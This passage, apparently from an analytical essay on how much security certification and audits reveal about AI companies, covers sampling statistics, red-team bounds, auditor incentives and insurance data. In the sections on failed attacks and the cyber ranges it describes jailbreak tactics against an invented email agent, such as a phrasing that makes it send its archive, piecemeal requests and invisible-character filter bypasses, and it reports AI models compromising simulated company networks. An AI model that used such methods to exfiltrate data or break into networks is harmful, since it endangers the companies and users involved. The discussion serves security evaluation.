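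P(none) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For Larkfield,

P(none) = (190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) ≈ 0.59.

The auditor therefore finds nothing wrong about 59 per cent of the time. With a sample of 20 the figure is 34 per cent, and the auditor would have to sample 51 records, over a quarter of the total, to bring it below 5 per cent.

A buyer has to infer the number of defects from a clean sample. If 50 of the 200 records were defective, a random sample of 10 would still be clean about 5 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten clean records therefore rule out only a defect rate above a quarter.

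Finding a fault is much more informative than finding none. At Larkfield's stage 2, three of the ten former employees in the sample could still log in. If only one in twenty former employees had kept access, a sample of ten would have included three or more of them about 1 per cent of the time, so the auditors could reasonably conclude that the problem was widespread.

Auditors also have two advantages that the formula leaves out. They need not sample at random, and an experienced auditor will look first at people who left in a hurry or had unusual access. This improves the odds if the auditor's instincts are good, although nobody can then calculate the chance of a miss. And they sample many routines. If five routines each had 10 defects in 200 records, the chance that all five samples of ten came back clean would be

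0.59⁵ ≈ 0.07.

An audit that checks a sample will probably catch a company that is careless everywhere, but it is a poor test of whether any particular fault exists. This matters for security because an intruder may need only one open account. If exactly one of 200 accounts is open, a random sample of ten has a 5 per cent chance of including it.

### Correcting a fault and correcting its cause

How a company responds to a finding matters more than the finding itself. In another invented case, 10 of Larkfield's 100 accounts are faulty, and the auditor samples 20 accounts and finds 2 of the faulty ones, which is the average result. Correcting only those 2 would leave 8, while correcting the cause might leave none. For example, the automatic link to the personnel database could close every account whose owner has left, including those the auditor never saw. A new rule that applies only to future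 leavers would stop the number from growing but leave the 8 open.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to find out whether similar nonconformities exist, so correcting only the 2 would not be enough. An auditor who returns to check has to tell several kinds of repair apart:

| What Larkfield did | Faults in the 20 accounts already sampled | Faults in the other 80 | Faults in accounts that fall due for closure later |
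|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the 2 faults found | 0 | 8 | About 1 in 10 |
| Searched all 100 accounts and corrected all 10 faults | 0 | 0 | About 1 in 10 |
| Corrected the 2 and changed the routine for future leavers | 0 | 8 | None |
| Corrected all 10 and changed the routine | 0 | 0 | None |

The original 20 accounts look the same in every row, so an auditor who asks only for proof that Larkfield closed the two accounts will accept the worst repair as readily as the best. In the second audit, the auditor has to draw one sample from the 80 accounts not examined before and another from accounts that fell due for closure after the repair.

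If 8 faults remain among the 80 accounts, a fresh sample of 20 has about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 24 would raise this to 95 per cent. A sample of 20 from all 100 accounts has an 84 per cent chance, because it would probably include accounts that Larkfield has already corrected.

The later accounts can take a long time to accumulate. If one in ten still goes wrong, the auditor must check 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault. A firm with eighty staff might take two or three years to lose 29 people. With only five leavers, the auditor would see nothing wrong 59 per cent of the time even if Larkfield had done nothing about the cause. It is then better to test the mechanism directly by creating a dummy employee, marking her as departed and checking that her account closes.

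Remediation also affects how much a buyer can infer from a pass. In an invented example, half of all applicants have sound security routines, and 90 per cent of the sound companies and 20 per cent of the weak ones pass. A buyer who learns that a company passed can raise the estimated chance that it is sound from 50 to 82 per cent. If weak companies can correct the listed faults until 70 per cent of them pass, the figure is only 56 per cent. Some of the weak companies will have become sound by then, which is the purpose of remediation, but the buyer cannot tell which ones without the list of findings and the cause and repair of each.

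### Advance notice

When the audit dates are agreed in advance, the right people are in the office, the records are ready, and the auditors spend their few days on evidence instead of looking for passwords and meeting rooms. A fixed date also makes companies do work they have postponed. If Larkfield closes forty old accounts the week before a visit, its customers are safer that week.

The auditors may mistake the week of the audit for a typical one. Suppose one account a month wrongly stays open, and Larkfield closes them all just before its yearly audit. The auditors find none, but the number climbs to twelve over the following year, so an intruder who arrives on a random day finds about six on average.

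Auditors can largely avoid this mistake by sampling events instead of the present state of the system. For each person who left during the year, they would compare the last day of work with the day the account closed, and they would see a cluster of closures shortly before their visit. They should also choose the names after they arrive and take the dates from system logs, which are harder to alter than a spreadsheet. Short-notice audits would help too, but certification bodies mainly reserve them for complaints and other special cases.

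### What 5,000 failed attacks show

Even careful sampling of records gives no direct evidence that a system resists attack. Getting that evidence requires attacking the system, as AIUC does in its quarterly tests of certified agents. Suppose testers send 5,000 hostile prompts (again an invented number) to Larkfield's email agent and none succeeds.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

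(1 − p)^5,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5,000) ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06 per cent.

A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. The result looks reassuring until one asks what an attacker could do with 5,000 attempts at that rate. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0006)^5,000 ≈ 0.95.

The bound is the rate at which 5,000 attempts would almost always produce at least one success, and the testers saw none. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 5,000 trials cannot establish that. A bound of one in a million would require about three million trials without a success.

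Attackers can afford thousands of attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower rate, writing 5,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens each would cost around 12 cents.

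Published failure rates can also be far above 0.06 per cent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusal, an attacker would need only 34 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI chose prompts meant to defeat the model, and a prompt that gets past the refusal still has to get past other safeguards, such as monitoring of high-risk accounts.

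### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

The calculation treats attacks as random draws from a fixed pool, but attackers choose what to send, so an average over the testers' prompts doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed. If one phrasing in 100,000 makes Larkfield's agent email its whole archive every time, testers who try 5,000 phrasings at random have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. They would probably report no successful attacks and an upper bound of 0.06 per cent. An attacker who later finds the phrasing would succeed on every attempt and could sell it to others.

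Attackers also learn from failed attempts. If the agent refuses to send "all contracts" but agrees to send "the Hendon lease", the attacker has found out something about the filter and can ask for the leases one at a time. The attempts are then no longer independent, so the formula doesn't apply.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives several reasons to distrust a single success rate. Repeating the session may not reproduce the rate. The rate also depends on whether the prompts suit the application, so a banking chatbot needs to be tested with attacks that concern banking. Filters that stop one style of jailbreak can do badly against another. In one study it reviews, attackers used tricks such as invisible characters and look-alike letters to get past widely used filters up to 100 per cent of the time, a weakness that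 five thousand prompts in ordinary spelling would not have revealed.

Grading the tests adds another source of error. Testers often use a model to decide whether each attack succeeded. If that model detects only 80 per cent of successful attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate rises from 0.06 to 0.075 per cent, even before attackers adapt their methods.

A clean run still has some value because it shows that the agent withstands the attacks in the test set. A vendor that fails such a test has urgent work to do. A clean run is more convincing if the testers were skilled, could change tactics after each refusal, and were rewarded for succeeding.

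### How quickly findings age

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This can happen if Larkfield changes its procedures or Tarnbrook releases a new model.

If major models came out at even intervals of 110 days, the average that Gomez and colleagues estimate, and each stayed in use until the next one, only about 30 per cent of models would be current on the day of an annual audit:

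110 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.30.

The auditors could read the other models' release records, but nobody would have tested those models as part of the audit. Quarterly tests, run every 91 days, would cover every model at least once, on average about six weeks after its release. That is a long time to leave a faulty agent in service, but much better than not testing it at all.

A finding can also age when neither company changes anything, because attackers get better tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures this with "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. As Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* recounts, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for cyber tasks at 80 per cent reliability was doubling every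 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. If the faster rate holds, the growth between checks is

- quarterly: 2^(3/4.7) ≈ 1.6 times;
- annual: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times.

Larkfield's stage 2 audit in May 2026 and its surveillance audit in August 2027 are fifteen months apart. At the trend rate, that would mean about ninefold growth, and the newer models that AISI tested by May were already ahead of the trend.

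### The Zero Energy results

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack, illustrate this growth. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Larkfield's stage 2 took place the following month.

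AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range models the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with a threat model, a reviewed security design and no planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, helped review the design. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the protections included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on each machine.

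The models began on a machine with network access but no login details. They had to recover the hashed (scrambled) password of the main administrator account in the research part of the network, which would give them control of its Windows systems. AISI gave them no other guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
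| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. OpenAI released all three models between July and November 2026, so the change from no solved runs to all runs solved happened well within one annual surveillance interval, and almost within a quarterly one. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, Larkfield's next audit was nine months away.

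In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found a smaller but still sharp increase on its own tests, which use real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on hard ones rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite".

The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It also bears on the testing problem, because an attacker that works this way does not draw prompts from a fixed pool, and a 0.06 per cent bound would offer little protection against it.

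Zero Energy was easier than a well-run company's network in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, unlike in public use. No security team was watching or responding, so the results don't show whether the models could have avoided detection. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was unusual because it was small and had no cloud services. But Zorz notes that better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

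Specialists had designed this network and others had reviewed the design, but a misconfigured router still let the models appear to be inside the network and reach protected services directly. A design review, like stage 1, can establish that a plan is sound, but it took an attack to show that one device did not follow the plan.

None of this means that a model can break into any certified company. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials (a government-backed certification scheme) or the Cyber Assessment Framework. Basic controls therefore still make a difference, and a certificate showing that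 they are in place is worth having.

The NCSC says that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Larkfield applied for certification in January 2026, so much of its risk assessment presumably dates from autumn 2025. The auditors may have been right to accept it in May. But if the assessment assumes that an intruder would need a skilled team and several weeks, Larkfield should not wait until August 2027 to revise it.

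Companies may get some warning before a new capability reaches models that criminals can download. The Decoder puts open-weight models about seven months behind the leading closed ones on The Last Ones, and KBY Technologies cites a lag of four to six months from AISI's reporting. The NCSC expects cyber capability like that of the Astra models to reach open models during 2027. A lag of four to seven months is long enough for a quarterly check to catch the change in time, but a company with annual audits could pass one just before a new capability appears and not have the next until after criminals can download it.

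The validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose would solve this problem only if they covered attackers. If Tarnbrook had changed nothing, a conclusion that lapses only when Tarnbrook changes its model would have stayed in force throughout the autumn of 2026. The conclusion would need a further condition, such as that no available model has solved a cyber range of a stated difficulty.

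### Whether the management system fills the gaps

Defenders of certification reasonably reply that a management system runs every day, and the auditors only check that it does. If Larkfield reviews its accounts each quarter, watches for new threats and fixes what it finds, they argue, the age of the last audit hardly matters.

Some recent evidence supports them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. A company that kept finding and fixing ordinary faults would have been a much harder target. Defenders can use the new models too. AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud systems, found misconfigurations, and plans to repeat the search as models improve. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes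 similar work across the public sector.

How much protection this gives depends on speed. In the long run, the average number of open faults equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time each stays open. Suppose two exploitable faults appear at Larkfield every month:

- if each stays open for three months, 2 × 3 = 6 are open at any time;
- if each stays open for a week, 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 are open at any time.

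Both versions of Larkfield could hold the same certificate, because the company largely sets its own patching deadlines. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. If Larkfield's policy allows thirty days and it always patches within that time, the auditors can confirm that it follows its process, but they ought to ask whether thirty days still suits the risk.

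The reply also depends on the routines actually running, but Larkfield's access reviews had mostly lapsed until the auditors noticed. An auditor can offer evidence that such routines work, but that evidence comes from the same small samples, so it cannot make up for the samples' weakness.

The company also cannot fix some faults itself. Larkfield can patch a server, but it cannot retrain Tarnbrook's model to ignore hidden instructions. It can limit what the agent may send, but only if someone anticipates the attack. Searching for faults also takes skilled work, even with good tools. In AISI's exercise, the methods that needed more human effort gave more conclusive results.

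A buyer can test the reply by comparing the faults auditors find on their own, before they see Larkfield's log of known problems, with the entries in that log. Suppose the auditors find five faults. If three are already in the log, Larkfield's routines catch roughly 60 per cent of what an outsider would notice. If none is there, the management system is not doing the job its defenders describe. Five faults are too few for a precise estimate, and the auditors and the company may overlook the same things, so the true share is probably lower. But auditors could record the comparison at every visit with little extra work, and over several years it would show whether the company finds its own faults.

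## Experiments and tests on auditors, audit records and controls

A clean sample helps a buyer only if the auditor reports honestly what was in it. Certified companies choose and pay their auditors, so they can switch auditors after a harsh report. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this arrangement can affect what auditors report.

### Who pays the auditor

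*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system with the same main conflict of interest as ISO certification, because the plant being audited hires and pays the auditor. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

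As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. But prices suggested that many auditors did not take all the measurements they reported. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.

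The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for the new system, leaving the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit;
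- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 19 per cent in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings met the limit 29 percentage points more often than the engineers' did.

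The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Better auditors cannot explain the whole change, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants that were not paying them.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants account for some of the difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

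The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just over the limit. Only the dirtiest plants were likely to face these penalties after an honest report, and those were the plants that reduced their pollution.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say which of the four parts had the largest effect, because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but all the auditors in the new system received it at the same time. The parts also seem to depend on one another. Without the checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned.

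### What carries over to security audits

Certification audits have the same conflict of interest, and Duflo and colleagues mention certification to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, as another market where the company hires its own auditor. But the 29-point gap doesn't apply to certification audits, because Gujarat's auditors could sell reports for less than an honest audit cost, whereas accredited certification bodies have to calculate and record the time each audit needs. This makes it harder to sell an audit that never took place, though an auditor can still spend the full time on site and grade leniently.

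The unannounced checks may be the most useful idea to borrow. Accreditation assessors sometimes observe an ISO audit, but an auditor who knows that someone is watching will presumably take more care. In Gujarat, auditors did not know which readings the engineers would check. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of a check, the chance that the engineers check at least one is

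1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

An accreditation body could similarly send a second team to repeat part of one audit in five.

A chimney keeps smoking after the auditor leaves, so an engineer can measure much the same emissions ten days later. Some security evidence is even easier to check. At Larkfield, the invented contract-search firm, a second auditor could look up the same ten former employees in the system logs and should get the same answers as the first.

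Resistance to attack is much harder to measure again. If a second tester breaks into Larkfield's email agent after the first one failed, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have been more skilled or had a newer model. Larkfield may also have changed the agent between the tests. Repeating the original prompts on a stored copy of the agent would show whether the first tester reported the results honestly, but not whether the prompts were hard enough.

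More honest security audits might also have less effect on companies than more honest audits had in Gujarat. The regulator there received the readings and could close a plant, whereas an ISO certification body keeps its findings confidential and can at most withdraw a certificate.

Central payment would need someone, perhaps an accreditation body or a group of large buyers, to collect the money and assign the auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when auditors need time to learn a client's business, which seems sensible for AI developers. They tentatively put the cost of the Gujarat reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they studied the reform for only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

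### How often assessors agree

Honest auditors can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In a University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) measured how often this happens. The thesis sets out 30 controls drawn from ISO/IEC 42001 and other frameworks and applies them to three invented organisations with weak, moderate and strong practices.

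Two people, a graduate student with experience of academic security audits and someone who worked in compliance, scored every control from 0 to 5. A score of 1 means the organisation has only made a verbal claim, 3 means it has formal documents and applies them consistently, and 5 means the control is automated and continually improving. The assessors gave the same score on 65 of the 90 controls (72.2 per cent) and differed by more than one point on only two.

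Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. For the strongest organisation, a bank, one assessor gave 6 threes, 22 fours and 2 fives, while the other gave 8 threes, 16 fours and 6 fives. If they had scattered those scores at random over the 30 controls, they would still have agreed on a share of

(6 × 8 + 22 × 16 + 2 × 6) / 30² ≈ 0.46.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. If the assessors agreed on 72 per cent of the bank's controls, as they did overall, kappa would be

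(0.72 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.48,

which statisticians usually call moderate.

The conditions of the test probably made agreement easier. Both assessors knew Bhaladhare and could see the score range she expected for each control. They also had the same files, whereas real auditors choose their own samples. A random sample of 10 from Larkfield's 200 access records, 10 of them defective, has a 59 per cent chance of being clean. If two auditors with identical judgement each draw one, the chance that both find a fault or both miss it is

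0.41² + 0.59² ≈ 0.52.

They would disagree nearly half the time about whether there was a problem, even before grading it. In an ISO audit, a difference in grading can also decide whether the company gets its certificate.

Assessors can also agree and both be wrong. Both gave the weakest organisation 3 out of 5 for adversarial testing and for privacy, although it had offered only verbal claims, for which the scale allows 1. Bhaladhare attributes the higher scores to professional judgement about whether the claims were plausible. But a buyer who saw a 3 for adversarial testing would reasonably expect there to be a test report.

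Bhaladhare also had an AI audit agent score the controls, and it gave both of these a 1. The agent came within half a point of the assessors' average on 81.1 per cent of controls. That is higher than the assessors' rate of agreement with each other, but the agent's test was easier. If one assessor gave 3 and the other 4, the average was 3.5, and the agent counted as agreeing whether it chose 3 or 4.

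If security auditing adopted Gujarat's checks, a second auditor's disagreement with a quarter of the first one's scores would not prove cheating, because honest people may differ that often. The direction of the differences is more revealing. In the thesis, they nearly cancelled out, and the two assessors' averages were within 0.07 points of each other for every organisation. In Gujarat, the auditors' errors were heavily skewed towards the result their clients wanted.

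### What a conforming record leaves out

Auditors may agree that a company meets a requirement without recording how well it does so. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) presents a method for adding this information to ISO/IEC 42001 audits of AI that controls physical machines, such as robots and driverless cars.

The assessment has 159 questions, one for each requirement in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard that an auditor can assess separately. For each question, an assessor records the evidence, whether the company meets the requirement, and how serious a failure would be. The software then checks these judgements against 26 rules in order, and the first rule that fits determines the finding: conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor or major nonconformity, or "not assessed".

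The assessor also scores each practice from 0 to 4 on five aspects of maturity: whether the company can trace decisions and evidence, carries out the practice consistently, monitors it, improves it, and coordinates it across the relevant parts of the system. Further rules convert the scores into a maturity level and compare it with a target, which is higher where a failure could do more harm. The assessor notes where in the system each practice belongs, such as the sensors, the control software or human supervision.

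Surve and colleagues tested the method on Meridian Robotics, an invented company that runs a fleet of mobile robots. They wrote its policies, risk records and internal messages, and gave it both strengths and weaknesses. Meridian had a well-tested emergency stop but did not monitor how its AI models performed in service. It had also left the network that carries stop commands out of the scope of its management system.

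Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 89.9 per cent. The other 16 produced seven major nonconformities, eight minor ones and one opportunity for improvement. Surve and colleagues then averaged the scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination, and counted an average of at least 2.5 as "high assurance". Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers, or 34.3 per cent, reached it. They chose this definition themselves, so they also tried four others:

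| Definition of high assurance | Conforming answers that reach it | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores at least 2.5 | 49 | 34.3% |
| Average of the three at least 2.25 | 63 | 44.1% |
| Average of the three at least 2.75 | 32 | 22.4% |
| Average of the three at least 2.5, and none below 2 | 43 | 30.1% |
| Average of all five scores at least 2.5 | 66 | 46.2% |

The choice can change the result for a single practice. If a practice scores 4 for traceability, 3 for consistent operation and 2 for each of the other three, the average of those three is 2.0, below the threshold, while the average of all five is 2.6, above it.

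These percentages do not show how common the problem is at real companies, since the researchers invented both the company and the categories. Meridian would also not have received a certificate, because it had seven major nonconformities. But even if it had corrected all 16 faults well enough for each to reach high assurance, the total at that level would have been only 65 of 159, or 41 per cent.

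A score below "high" is not always a problem either. A rule on numbering documents hardly needs coordination between the sensors and the steering, and *CEDAR-42001* sets lower targets for practices that carry less risk. The individual scores are more useful than the headline figure. Monitoring averaged 1.86 and coordination 1.65, compared with 2.78 for traceability. These averages show that Meridian was much better at documenting its decisions than at checking their results, which a customer could not learn from a list of conforming clauses.

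Surve and colleagues also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the American company Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, but then pulled over, as it was programmed to, with the pedestrian still underneath. Investigators later found fault with how Cruise had communicated with the authorities.

Public documents contained enough evidence to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. It helps to record where a weakness lies, because an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could give the same grade to two findings that need entirely different repairs. For example, one major nonconformity concerned the completeness of Cruise's communication, which is a matter for management, while another concerned the decision to move after a collision, which engineers would have to correct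 in the control software.

The count of 50 out of 51 is weak evidence about Cruise as a whole, because accident reports describe what went wrong and rarely mention routines that worked. It also does not show that an audit would have prevented the accident. The researchers already knew what had happened, while an auditor visiting a month earlier would have had to ask what the taxi did when someone was trapped beneath it.

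### Whether the controls would have stopped real attacks

A company with an honest auditor and mature processes is still unprotected if its controls do not stop attackers. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the controls required by Cyber Essentials, the British certification scheme, do so. The scheme requires five kinds of control: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt software updates.

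A security company gave the researchers confidential reports on 50 real incidents among its clients, and 45 of the reports had enough detail to use. Most incidents began with phishing or a known software flaw, and nine involved ransomware. For each incident, a researcher drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces the breach back through the events that made it possible. The researcher then marked each link where a control could have stopped the attacker. A second researcher reviewed the diagram, and a third settled any disagreement.

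In one attack, intruders using the Black Basta ransomware got in, created accounts, turned off the antivirus software, moved between machines and encrypted the servers. Secure configuration could have stopped the first malicious program from running, and a firewall could have blocked remote connections later. To address other steps, the researchers had to look beyond Cyber Essentials to measures such as staff training and backups.

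| What the researchers counted | Total | Cyber Essentials controls enough | Other controls enough | Both kinds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in all the attacks | 209 | 108 | 46 | 55 |
| Incidents, at the earliest step of the first phase | 45 | 25 | 1 | 19 |
| Incidents, over the whole first phase | 45 | 17 | 0 | 28 |

The five controls could therefore have stopped 25 of the 45 attacks, or 56 per cent, at the first step, including six of the nine ransomware attacks. Badva and colleagues found firewalls and secure configuration relevant to 39 incidents, and software updates relevant to only 19. The most useful additions were logging and monitoring, which would have helped in 26 incidents, and staff training, which would have helped in 23.

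A 2015 study found that the same scheme's controls dealt with 131 of 200 software vulnerabilities. This share is somewhat higher, but the difference does not show a decline, because the 2015 study counted software flaws and the later one counted complete attacks.

The 56 per cent figure is a judgement made in hindsight, and it assumes that each control would have worked as intended. It is also based only on successful attacks. If the victims lacked basic controls, the sample overrepresents attacks that those controls would have stopped. None of the attacks targeted an AI model, so the study gives no evidence about prompt injection. It is still relevant to AI companies because their servers and staff accounts are exposed to the same methods as anyone else's.

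Badva and colleagues studied controls and do not report whether any victims were certified. A certificate shows that an assessor was satisfied on a particular date, but a control may have lapsed by the day of an attack, as Larkfield's access reviews did.

The value of a certificate also depends on what uncertified companies do. Suppose, using invented figures, that the necessary controls are working at 80 per cent of certified companies on the day of an attack and at 60 per cent of uncertified ones. Of the 45 attacks, the controls could stop 25 at the first step. Certified companies would stop 25 × 0.8 = 20 of these and uncertified ones 25 × 0.6 = 15, a difference of only five. Finding the real difference requires data on how often certified and uncertified companies suffer breaches.

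## Data on certified firms

To measure the effect of certification on intrusions, a researcher would ideally take several thousand similar companies, certify a random half, and count the intrusions in each half. The available studies instead use surveys, insurance claims and share prices, and the certified companies in them also differ from the uncertified ones in other ways.

### Why certified firms are hard to compare

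Careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, attribute this to cost. A company that already meets most of the requirements pays for little more than the audit, while one that doesn't must first train its staff and change its routines. A certified firm may therefore have few breaches because of habits it had before it was certified.

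Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind searched the websites of German companies and found that larger and more innovative firms were more likely to hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Such firms also attract attackers. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of large Israeli firms in high-risk industries with a significant internet presence had to handle an attack within a year, compared with 20 per cent of small firms with low revenue and little internet presence.

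Some companies also buy security because they have been breached. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 publicly traded American companies that had just announced an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and 31 of them already had a breach on record. Anyone who counted breaches at certified firms without checking the dates would include those 31. This matters less for Cyber Essentials. DSIT, the British technology ministry, surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders for its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). Hardly any gave a past incident as their main reason for certifying, while 35 per cent named a contract requirement.

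Breaches are also under-reported. Özmen and colleagues studied the public communications of 35 certified Finnish technology companies and found few mentions of breaches. A certified firm may also notice intrusions that a firm without logs would miss, which makes its record look worse.

Finally, a breach may start in a part of the company that the certificate doesn't cover. In *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, Mirtsch (2023) notes that organisations often certify only the IT department or a data centre. If someone broke into Larkfield through its Lisbon research team, which is outside the scope of its certificate, a database would still record a breach at a certified company.

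Mirtsch's own survey of German organisations shows how easily such data can mislead. She asked whether the organisation had ever had an incident affecting important information. Subtracting the adopters of ISO/IEC 27001 from her totals gives this comparison:

| | Incident | No incident | Did not know or did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 adopters of ISO/IEC 27001 | 16 (30%) | 18 (34%) | 19 (36%) |
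| 127 other organisations | 28 (22%) | 72 (57%) | 27 (21%) |

In Mirtsch's survey, the breach rate was eight percentage points higher among adopters of the standard, although she writes that they had fewer breaches. The gap doesn't show that the standard does harm, because it could easily be chance in a sample this small, and some incidents may have happened before adoption. Only 20 of the 53 adopters were certified. Özmen and colleagues nevertheless cite the survey as evidence that certified organisations had fewer breaches.

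### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The most favourable figures come from British insurance data. DSIT cites 2022 data in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80 per cent fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. The NCSC later put the difference at 92 per cent, using data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate.

Insurance claims have an advantage over surveys because a company must report a loss to be compensated for it. Comparing firms with the same policy also removes differences in coverage, but not differences between the firms themselves, and certificate holders are unusual. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible British organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent. According to DSIT, 59 per cent of businesses that use the scheme had held security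 training, against 15 per cent of those that don't, and 66 per cent had a formal incident response plan, against 18 per cent. Certification may have prompted some of this work, but the users surveyed thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the technical controls without it.

An invented example shows how large a gap selection alone could produce. The certificate has no effect, careful firms make claims on 0.2 per cent of policies a year, and careless firms on 2 per cent. If 90 per cent of certified firms and 10 per cent of uncertified firms are careful, the claim rates are

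- certified: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38 per cent;
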